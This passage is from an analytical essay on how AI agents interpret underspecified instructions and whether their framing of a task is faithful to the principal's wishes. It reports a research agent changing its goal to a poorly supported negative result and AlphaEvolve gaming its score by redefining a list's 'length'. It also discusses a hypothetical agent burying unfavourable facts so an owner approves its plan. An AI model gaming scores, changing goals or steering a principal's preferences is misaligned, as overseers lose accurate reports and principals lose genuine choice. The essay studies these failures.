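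In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could complete a whole research project. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credits for experiments. Each agent's goal was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers behind the original papers graded one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

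The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. They went wrong later, when those ideas started to fail. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector that flags when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

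An agent can have good reason to change the goal. If the evidence had shown that no detector was possible, saying so would have been more useful than another failed design. Here the evidence was too thin to show this, so the change was mainly a failure of skill. The set-up may also have encouraged the change, because the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report that it had failed.

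Both agents also stopped too early. They left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it and their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. They answered its criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A researcher who mainly fears false claims in the literature might also choose a modest negative result over an ambitious idea that could be wrong. But the principal had asked for a paper that a leading conference would accept, and these papers fell well short of that.

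Two projects are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or just got stuck on their first ideas. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Agents do much better when somebody else sets the objective. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems, each with a score to improve. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent wrote the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. The main measure was the best expert's computing time to reach a given score divided by the model's, so a result of 2 means the model needed half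 as much time. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt.

Who sets the objective is not the only difference from Kirgis and colleagues' study. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' advantage on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems for their quick feedback. Opus 5.5 might well do better than Opus 4.8 on the two unpublished questions.

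Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste to include picking interesting problems, but they measured only how well a model chooses experiments once it has a problem. People who disagree about what to study could still agree on who is better at this skill. The study's scoring gives a model little opportunity to question the objective. When Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data.

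## Whether the principal has an intention to follow

Under nearly the same instructions from Fujimura, one model chose to study the translation of Japanese weather warnings and another chose traces of disease in sewage. Premise 3 is that questions like "Which study did Fujimura want?" often have no answer, because the principal's intention doesn't determine a single frame. A critic would say that there is an answer and the agent just hasn't found it.

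### Six meanings of "what she wants"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, what she meant by them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values as she or her society defines them.

Suppose the bookshop's owner typed "improve my business" while worrying about the rent. The table adds other facts about her and shows which frame each of Gabriel's levels could support.

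| Level | What is true of the owner | Frame it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | She typed "improve my business" | Any of the three plans |
| Expressed intentions | She meant that the shop should earn more | Plan A, for profit |
| Revealed preferences | She has run author evenings for years, although they lose money | Plan B, for events |
| Informed preferences | She would want a shorter week if she knew that long hours would force her to close in three years | Plan C, for free time |
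| Interests | A salaried job would be better for her health | Selling the shop |
| Values | She believes that employers should keep staff if they can afford to | Plan B, for jobs |

In this version of the story she did mean something definite, so premise 3 is false here. The premise is about the version in which she meant only that the shop should get better. A critic can then look further down the table for something that specifies what she left open.

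The critic's argument has a limit, because an agent that sells the shop isn't doing what the owner wants if the idea would horrify her, even if selling is best for her. Acting on her interests or on moral values, whether or not she asks, is value alignment. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines values too vaguely, and proposes that a person's values are the criteria she uses in choosing, except those that are only means to something else. That definition allows a partial exception, because if the owner has already turned down savings to keep her staff, her belief about employers is also evidence of what she wants.

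Behaviour alone is a weak guide to what the owner intends because, as Gabriel points out, many different goals would explain the same behaviour. She may run the author evenings because she loves them, because she hopes they will bring in customers later, or because she can't say no to her friends. The critic's best option is to appeal to the preferences the owner would have if she knew more.

### Five reasons for a gap in the instruction

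An instruction can leave a point open for at least five reasons.

1. The owner has a settled wish that the agent doesn't know. She decided last month to stop opening on Sundays, but told only her accountant.
2. She has a tacit wish, which she has never put into words but would recognise at once. She has never thought about greetings cards, but she would turn down any plan that put them where the poetry is.
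3. Her wish depends on facts that nobody has found yet. She wants to open late on Thursdays if it pays for itself.
4. Her wishes conflict with one another, or with those of the other people who own the business.
5. She has no wish on the point.

Cases where the principal has conflicting wishes, or none, directly support premise 3. Cases where her wish is settled, tacit or conditional do not, because her intention already determines an answer and the agent only has to discover that intention or the missing facts.

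Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, use similar distinctions to classify 198 interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design. One of their examples of an unexpressed wish is a parent who knows exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria. They also separate two ways of having no specific answer in mind. A person may be indifferent, so that any reasonable choice will do, or she may care but not have formed a wish yet. In the second case, she would form the wish by seeing the alternatives, accepting some and rejecting others.

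The owner probably doesn't care how the agent lays out its spreadsheet. She probably does care whether her shop exists for profit or for the town, even if she has never compared the two. The argument about framing concerns value choices, so it mostly depends on cases like the second, where the owner cares but may not have formed a wish. Ram and colleagues found that much of their sample of designs was built for people who are indifferent or undecided. But they classified what each design assumes about its users, so their review can't show how often users are actually undecided.

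Conflicting wishes don't always leave a choice open either. If the owner wants more money and more free time, but would say without hesitation that her health comes first, that ranking is itself a settled wish. Premise 3 requires conflicts that no such ranking resolves.

A firm, such as a bookshop owned by three equal partners, can lack a ranking even if everyone in it has one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that one can't say whether an AI is aligned without saying for whom, since the people who own, use and live with a system often want different things.

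- The first cares about profit and ranks the plans A, C, B.
- The second wants a meeting place for the town, and failing that would take the money, so she ranks them B, A, C.
- The third wants a shorter week, and failing that as many jobs as possible, so he ranks them C, B, A.

Two of the three partners prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the partners vote on two of the plans and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An agent that arranges the votes would therefore decide the result by choosing their order. A partnership agreement that gave one partner the final say would solve this, but a small business may not have such an agreement.

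### Intentions as partial plans

People often intend to do something before they have settled the details. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans. In his précis of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he explains that these plans are partial because people have limited resources for working everything out in advance. Someone who decides in March to spend September in Lisbon can choose a hotel later, when she knows more.

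*Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes several requirements that Bratman thinks apply to anyone with a partial plan. When the time comes, she has to fill in the plan with smaller plans that will work. She must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must fit her beliefs. She also needs a special reason to abandon a plan once she has adopted it.

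An agent that takes over a half-finished plan can meet these demands too. If the owner has promised her six employees their jobs until next summer, the agent has to reject plan A, because it keeps only four. The agent also needs to fill in only as much of the plan as the work currently requires. It can renegotiate the rent and correct the accounts, which would help under any plan, and leave other decisions open until something depends on them.

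But plans B and C both fit the promise, and Bratman's demands don't rank the options that meet them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a design for a rational agent that reasons from ends to means and weighs competing alternatives. When the owner fills in her own plan, she weighs the options by her own wishes, including any she has acquired since she made it. Someone else who fills it in needs a way to decide how to weigh them. The traveller to Lisbon has settled her end and left only the means open, whereas "improve my business" leaves part of the end open as well.

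Bratman also distinguishes intentions from desires. A desire is one consideration among others, while an intention settles what a person will do unless she reconsiders. If the owner says she would love to have her Sundays back, she may be expressing only a desire, but an agent that treats the remark as a decision will start closing the shop on Sundays. Ram and colleagues found that the vast majority of the systems they reviewed did not make this distinction and acted on whatever the user communicated.

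### Preferences that people form when asked

People may have no fixed preference even between two simple bets. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments on this, including one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet gives an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
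- The riskier bet gives a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets are worth the same on average:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Gamblers choosing between a safer bet and a riskier one picked each about equally often. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. It is hard to say which bet these people preferred.

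Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws more attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a restaurant dinner or a week's cinema pass.

Similar reversals affect how far ahead people seem to look. In another experiment, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years. But when asked to state the smallest immediate payment they would accept instead of each sum, 75% put a higher value on the later one. An agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the bookseller's time horizon depending on whether it asked her to choose or to name a price.

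Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but found the same reversals. The reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. None of these conditions apply to a shop owner choosing between plans A and C, since she will probably make the decision once and wait a year for the results.

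People may still sometimes know what they want. Slovic's conclusion is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The casino percentages also imply that about half the gamblers ranked the two bets the same way both times, even though the bets were equal on average, which gave them little reason to strongly prefer either.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

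Some choices may stay open no matter how carefully a person thinks about them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose the owner has studied plans A and C for a week and judges that neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to plan C would make it better than plan A. Now suppose plan C's profit rises by £500 a year. The new plan is clearly better than the old plan C, but she may still not judge it better than plan A, which would mean that A and C were not equal.

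One objection is that the owner simply doesn't know which plan is better. Chang answers that someone may find coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than tea, even if the tea is made slightly more fragrant. It would be odd to tell her that one of them really tastes better to her and she hasn't noticed. This answer works less well for business plans, since the owner could easily be wrong about how she would feel after a year of 55-hour weeks.

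Other philosophers think that "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is, or that the options can't be compared at all. Chang argues against the last view by observing that Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one tiny step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Which of these views is right matters little for premise 3, because on all of them the owner's values don't determine a single plan. More thought could uncover a ranking only if there is one and she doesn't know it.

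In later work, Chang argues that a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to prefer it. Presumably the commitment has to be her own. An agent that picks plan C for her may have picked a good plan, but it hasn't discovered a commitment she had already made.

### Mathematicians who revised their problems

People who use AI agents for open-ended work change their instructions as they go. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians, all faculty or senior researchers, who used AlphaEvolve for three months. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new version, and an AI assistant can draft all three from a short request. The mathematicians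 chose their own problems and created more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and logged how they set up each experiment.

Most of the mathematicians began with a brief description and expected to correct it. One thought it would be easier to see what the system guessed than to work out the whole request beforehand. The mathematicians often ran an exploratory experiment, watched how it went and restarted with a different definition. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", the process of discovering, framing and refining a problem by interacting with an AI system.

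One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting the cuts didn't show AlphaEvolve whether it was getting closer, so the participant asked for partial scores, in which 5.1 would mean six cuts but nearly five. The number of edges sliced was a natural partial score, but in this kind of problem slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing all of them, so a team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Other changes closed loopholes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve raised the score without solving anything by creating a new kind of list and changing what its "length" meant.

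These examples support premise 3 less than the word "intentmaking" suggests. The participant wanted the same thing throughout, to slice every edge with the fewest cuts, and changed only the score used to steer AlphaEvolve towards it. The loopholes involve tacit wishes, since any mathematician would see at once that redefining "length" isn't a solution. Better support comes from participants' remarks that the system made it easy to try ideas they would otherwise have left alone, since some of those ideas may have become definite problems only during the work. But Bäuerle and colleagues don't count how often the aim itself changed.

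The conditions were also unusually good for revising a problem. The participants faced no strict limits on computing, could ask the developers for advice, and worked on problems whose answers a program can check. A bookseller who wants a better shop can't test 200 versions of it to find out what she means by "better".

### When the agent helps to form the wish

If people form their wishes while they work, whoever they work with can influence what they end up wanting. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine-learning methods for alignment tend to treat a user's intent as "latent but stable", something that already exists for the model to recover. The paper warns that a model may finish a task before the person has worked out what she wants, and that its first answer may anchor her later thinking. If the bookseller's agent first sends her a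 polished twenty-page plan for raising profit, she may spend the evening correcting its figures without asking whether profit was her goal.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this influence as their starting point. Many models of alignment treat a person's preferences as a fixed standard for judging what the AI does. Kanwal and Tran instead include them among the things that the AI can change. Let x be the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the AI's action and m the way the AI presents things to her. Then

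(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

Her next preferences, like her next beliefs and the next state of the world, therefore depend probabilistically on what the AI does now and how it presents it.

Suppose the agent sends the owner a chart of her profits every morning. At first she values an hour of free time at £15, so she prefers plan C to plan A, which would earn her only £12 for each extra hour of work. After a month she values an hour at £13, and after two months at £11. She now prefers plan A, and the agent can truthfully report that it is doing what she wants.

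Kanwal and Tran don't think an AI could or should avoid all such influence, but they propose five limits on it. An AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values against one another, or lead her to an outcome she will reject when she looks back. It shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

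Kanwal and Tran limit how far her preferences can shift from a baseline, meaning how those preferences would have developed under some other policy. If she would have gone on valuing an hour at £15 without the charts, the gap is £2 after one month and £4 after two. A rule that caps the gap at £3 would forbid the second month of charts. They also cap the sum of the gaps over time, so that a small shift can't last indefinitely.

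The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the alternative is a human bookkeeper who would have sent her the same charts, the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies with context, and that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further value judgements. The framework is theoretical, and the large-scale evidence they cite comes mostly from social media and recommendation systems, not from agents doing delegated work.

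Human advisers influence people's wishes too. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains the treatments helps to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. This is harder if nobody can tell who contributed what. Ram and colleagues find that AI systems seldom record which parts of a jointly formed intention came from the user, and warn that people may mistake a system's suggestion for their own idea. The owner may therefore have a clear intention by the end of the task, but it may be a poor check on the agent's frame because the agent helped to produce it.

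### What she would choose if she saw the plans clearly

A critic can accept this account of how people form wishes and still deny premise 3. Even if the owner has never considered the three plans, there may be a fact about which one she would choose if she had clear descriptions, accurate forecasts and time to think. Similarly, someone who has never eaten a mango may already be the sort of person who would like one. On this view, the agent can try to predict the owner's choice and doesn't have to invent a wish for her.

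This is a strong reply. It explains how an agent can be right or wrong about a wish the owner has never expressed. It also covers wishes that depend on undiscovered facts, and even many unformed wishes, since Ram and colleagues define these by what a person would accept or reject after seeing the alternatives.

But the reply works only if she would choose the same plan under every fair presentation. Otherwise her choice would depend on the presentation, and the agent needs some further reason to act on one choice rather than another.

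An agent could tell her that plan A earns £15,000 a year more than plan C and takes 1,250 more hours. Or it could tell her that the extra work pays £12 an hour. Both descriptions are accurate, and she could work out the second from the first. Yet she might choose plan A if she read the first and thought of what £15,000 would do for the shop. If she read the second, she might feel insulted by the rate and choose plan C. The casino experiment makes this plausible, because the gamblers had full information about both bets and many still ranked them differently when the question changed. Kanwal and Tran also cite survey research in which question order affects the answers.

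The critic can answer that the principal should see both descriptions and resolve any inconsistency before choosing. That would be a better test of what she wants. The markets in which reversals disappeared also suggest that people can become consistent. However, people were penalized for inconsistency in those markets, so they may have learned a stable preference there instead of discovering one they already had. The principal also has to read one description first, and it may anchor how she reads the other.

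A better answer is that presentation matters most when the options are closely matched. If the owner had to choose between plan C and a plan that earned £1,000 more for the same 1,250 extra hours, the extra work would pay 80p an hour, and few owners would accept that under any honest description. Many frames for a task are probably as easy to rule out as that plan, so Premise 3 is more plausible about the few that remain after the agent has ruled out the obviously worse ones. If Chang is right, some of those will be on a par, and slightly improving one won't settle the choice between them.

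What a person would choose can also differ from what she wants. If the owner had to call heads or tails, she would call one, and a good enough model of her might predict which. That wouldn't show that she had wanted that side. The same may be true of a choice between two plans that are on a par for her.

It seems reasonable to say that the owner's intention determines a frame if she would choose that frame, and not at random, under every fair presentation. People will disagree about whether some presentations are fair, such as describing plan A as keeping four jobs or as cutting two, but leaving the jobs out is plainly unfair. By this standard, her intention will often rule out some frames without selecting one of the rest. For example, she might reject plan A however the agent described it, but choose whichever of B and C she read about first. An agent that recommended plan A would then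 be going against her wishes, but one that went ahead with either B or C would not.

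## When an agent's frame is faithful to the principal

According to premise 4, a choice of frame is faithful only if the principal's wishes determine it. This implies that if the bookshop's owner would reject plan A but accept either plan B or plan C, an agent that picks plan B isn't faithfully carrying out her wishes. Whether that is right depends on what faithfulness requires. The agent may only have to mean well, or it may also have to be correct about what she wants, have her permission, or get her approval.

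### Alignment as a motive

Christiano set out his definition of intent alignment in 2018. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an operator wants. The assistant can be aligned and still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or not know everything the operator cares about. Learning more about the operator would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because "aligned" describes the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability.

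In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to get H whatever H wants. By the same reasoning, an agent that plans for profit because it thinks the bookseller wants profit is aligned, even if she would rather have her Sundays off.

An aligned AI also has to decide when to ask. Christiano thought it should weigh how much the choice between apples and oranges matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge when to ask and still be aligned, so an agent that frames a task without asking isn't misaligned for that reason alone.

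Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise and that "what H wants" was an even bigger problem than "trying". He saw making the phrase clear enough to guide an AI as part of the alignment problem.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, contrasted two ways of dividing up the work. Engineers could define the behaviour they want from an AI and then find a way to get it. Or, as in Christiano's approach, they could build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah liked the second division because it puts the most urgent problem in the first step, motivation. A well-motivated AI will still make mistakes, but they are much less likely to cause human extinction.

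Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, agreed that the division could be useful but objected that it moves some urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", which implies that they matter less. These include helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai also worried that an AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano replied that a definition shouldn't set priorities, and that he didn't find it obvious that alignment mattered more than these other problems.

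Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had done so. Dai asked how an AI could recognise such actions without already knowing what people value. Suppose the bookshop's agent puts the poetry in storage for a month to try out greetings cards. It can put the books back afterwards, but the poetry group that met by those shelves may have moved to a café. Whether the agent has reversed its action depends on whether the owner cares about the group.

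Dai also asked how badly an AI could misunderstand H before it no longer counted as trying to do what H wants. Christiano didn't offer an exact line but gave a clear case on each side. An AI that does something terrible without realizing that H would object has made a moral error but is still aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because it hides the plot knowing that H wouldn't want it.

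Most framing mistakes are failures of competence in Shah's division. An agent that wrongly thinks the owner wants profit, for example, needs better information about her. But even a perfectly competent agent that knew everything about her could not use that knowledge to choose between plans B and C, because she has no wish that favours either. Its motive would rule out only plan A, so something other than its motive or competence has to settle the choice.

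### Five tests and three owners

Three versions of the bookshop story help compare possible tests of faithfulness. In each, the agent chooses a plan and starts carrying it out without asking.

- The contented owner would be pleased with any of the three plans. The agent picks plan A.
- The steered owner receives a twenty-page report after a month of plan A. It gives the higher profit on page 1 and her 55-hour week on page 19. Every figure is correct, and she approves. If both figures had been on page 1, she would have wanted plan C.
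- The undecided owner would reject plan A. She cares which of the other plans she gets but has no wish that favours either. The agent looks sincerely for such a wish, doesn't find one, and picks plan B out of a taste for lively bookshops. "Taste" here means a leaning that comes from its training and not from anything it knows about her.

| The frame is faithful if… | Contented owner | Steered owner | Undecided owner |
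|---|---|---|---|
| the agent was trying to do what she wants | Yes | Only if it didn't mean to mislead her | Yes |
| it matches what she actually wants | Yes, but so would the others | No | She has no wish to match |
| she authorised it beforehand | Only if her words or aims allow plan A | Only if her words or aims allow plan A | Only if they allow both plans and leave the choice to the agent |
| she would have agreed to it beforehand | Yes | Not if she had seen plan C | Yes, but perhaps not to how the agent chose |
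| she endorses it afterwards | Yes | Yes | Probably, as she would have endorsed plan C |

In the case of the steered owner, whether the agent passes the test depends on why it put her working hours on page 19. If it did so to keep her from objecting, it resembles Christiano's secret plotter and fails. If it was only copying the usual layout of a business plan, it passes, but she still ends up with a plan she wouldn't have chosen, so a good motive isn't enough to protect her.

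Matching the steered owner's actual wish is a better test of an agent's success than of its faithfulness. An agent that cared nothing about her might have picked plan C because that plan needed less computing time. She would have got the plan she wanted, but few people would call the agent faithful. An agent that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has failed to match the wish, but nobody would accuse it of replacing that wish with another aim.

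The contented owner is a problem for premise 4. Her wishes don't pick out plan A, so the premise implies that choosing it was unfaithful. But choosing plan B or plan C would then be unfaithful too, and no agent could serve her faithfully, because she would accept any of the plans. That can't be right. She allowed plan A without choosing it, but the agent hasn't replaced any of her aims with another.

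The case of the undecided owner is harder to dismiss. She has a stake in the choice and might have formed a wish if she had known about it. An agent that picks for her may have taken away her chance to form a wish, even though it hasn't displaced one.

### What the principal authorised

The law has long had rules for what someone may do on another person's behalf. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of these rules in American law, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when it decides how to act. If the agent knows that the principal means something unusual by a word, the unusual meaning applies. Otherwise the agent should read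 the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty.

This standard requires more than good motives, but it doesn't require the agent to be correct. Someone who sincerely but foolishly takes "improve my bookshop" to mean "sell it" has no authority to sell. Someone who reasonably believes that the owner wants oranges may buy them, even if she no longer wants them. These rules were written for people, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so they apply to an AI agent only by analogy.

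The instruction "improve my bookshop" would probably authorise a human manager to renegotiate the rent and reorder the stock. If the manager knew that the owner had promised six people their jobs until summer, the instruction wouldn't authorise plan A. If the owner had often said that a good bookshop is full of events, it might authorise plan B. Without clues like these, a reasonable reader might decide that the instruction allows several plans, or that it allows the manager to draw up plans but not to choose one. An instruction to recommend something gives less authority than an instruction to do it.

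Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared an AI's objective to an incomplete contract, because engineers can't write an objective that covers everything they care about, just as parties to a contract can't foresee everything. In their example, a robot has a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot may knock the vase over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around it, even if the contract mentioned only boxes, because law and custom supply many terms that nobody writes down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to fill gaps from the norms of the community around them.

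Shared norms would fill some gaps in the bookseller's instruction. They rule out lying to her suppliers or publishing her customers' addresses, so she shouldn't have to mention either. They are less useful for choosing a measure of success. Most towns have no norm about whether a bookseller should prefer £15,000 to 1,250 free hours, and people generally agree that she should decide. Norms can therefore narrow the range of permitted frames without selecting one.

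### Agreement before the work and approval after it

When nobody has given permission, an agent might ask what its principal would have agreed to. Courts sometimes fill a gap in a contract similarly, by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had considered the issue. This test works well for the steered owner, because someone who had seen both plans on one page would have chosen plan C.

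But agreeing to a plan is different from choosing it. If the agent had offered the steered owner only plan A, she might well have said yes. The test is useful only if she imagines choosing among the serious alternatives, and then the agent has to decide which ones are serious.

The test can also apply to the method of choosing. The undecided owner would have agreed to plan B as readily as to plan C, but she might not have agreed to let the agent's taste decide between them. If asked in advance, she might have told the agent to pick the plan that is easier to undo, or to call her. An agent that can't reach her can still consider which method she would have accepted, and that question may have a clearer answer than which plan to choose.

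An agent that correctly predicts she would agree still doesn't have her permission. Taking a neighbour's ladder without asking is a small offence if he would certainly have lent it, but it is still taking it without permission. Permission matters more when the prediction is uncertain and the agent is about to change two people's jobs.

Endorsement afterwards is the easiest test to apply, because the owner can say whether she is happy. It is also easy to pass, as the steered owner's agent does even though she approved a plan she wouldn't have chosen. Agency law has a partial remedy. A principal can ratify something an agent did without authority, which gives it the same legal effect as if she had authorised it. But the ratification doesn't bind her if she didn't know the important facts and didn't realise that she lacked them. This rule protects an owner whose agent left out her working hours,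 but gives her less protection if the agent put them on page 19.

An AI can also affect what people weigh when they approve something. In one of Anthropic's examples of a "value judgment distortion", someone who actually values creative fulfilment starts to give more weight to job titles and pay. The company could see only snapshots of people's lives in their conversations with its model Claude, so it measured the potential for such distortions and couldn't confirm that they had done harm.

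The owner is also more likely to approve a plan once the work is under way. If the agent has already hired two more people for plan B, she would have to dismiss them to switch back, and she may approve the plan only because reversing it is now harder than keeping it. An honest agent should consider this before treating her approval as proof that it understood her.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

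Two leading AI companies have published documents on how their models should interpret people's wishes. OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend.

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think things over. For example, someone may later regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise this before sending it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as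 a decision the user has already made. In terms of the five tests, what a principal would have agreed to gives the agent a reason to speak up but doesn't replace her permission.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Model Spec's new rules on using past conversations and other context. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent might pay invoices automatically but check with the user when a supplier's bank details change.

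These rules would help the steered owner, since an agent following them would have to tell her it had assumed she wanted profit. OpenAI also tells the model to approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. The model shouldn't infer a preferred perspective from what it thinks people want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

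The rules help less when the owner is undecided. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in hard cases. Almost anyone would check changed bank details, which are a familiar sign of fraud, but an agent choosing between events and free time has no such obvious sign that its choice needs checking.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI compares this to the scope of work that a consulting firm submits to a client. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000. A good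 scope should also settle the most important uncertainties about the user's "goals and values". Once the user and agent have agreed on the scope, the agent may not go beyond it without permission, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

Another rule in the same edition closely resembles premise 4. A model may pursue only goals that its instructions entail, not others such as revenue for OpenAI. Read strictly, this would forbid all three plans, because "improve my bookshop" does not entail profit, events or free time. But OpenAI also wanted models to fill in missing details and avoid trivial questions. It told them to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person unless told or shown otherwise.

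This assumption works well when the principal has a wish that the agent doesn't know. If most booksellers want profit, this one probably does too. But the undecided owner has no wish to infer, so following the average gives her what other people want. This may be a reasonable way to choose, and it is easier to predict than an agent's taste, but the agent should not report that it has discovered her preference.

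*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments. Claude should also consider the aim behind a request. A person who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so it should point out other bugs it notices. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. On long tasks where waiting would waste a lot of time, it should look for a way to ask someone, or continue working while keeping its choices clear and reversible.

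The companies differ more on what should guide a model besides its instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh being helpful to its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products) against other values. The difference is one of emphasis, since the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also asks for care towards the people a model's actions affect, and Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions.

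Both documents describe the companies' goals. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### Whether intent alignment is enough

People who think intent alignment fully covers framing can accept almost everything above. On their view, framing is one of many things an agent does while trying to help. An agent that frames the task badly, or doesn't ask when it should, has made a mistake. The bookseller wants her agent to handle gaps in her instruction sensibly, so an agent that does this is doing what she wants.

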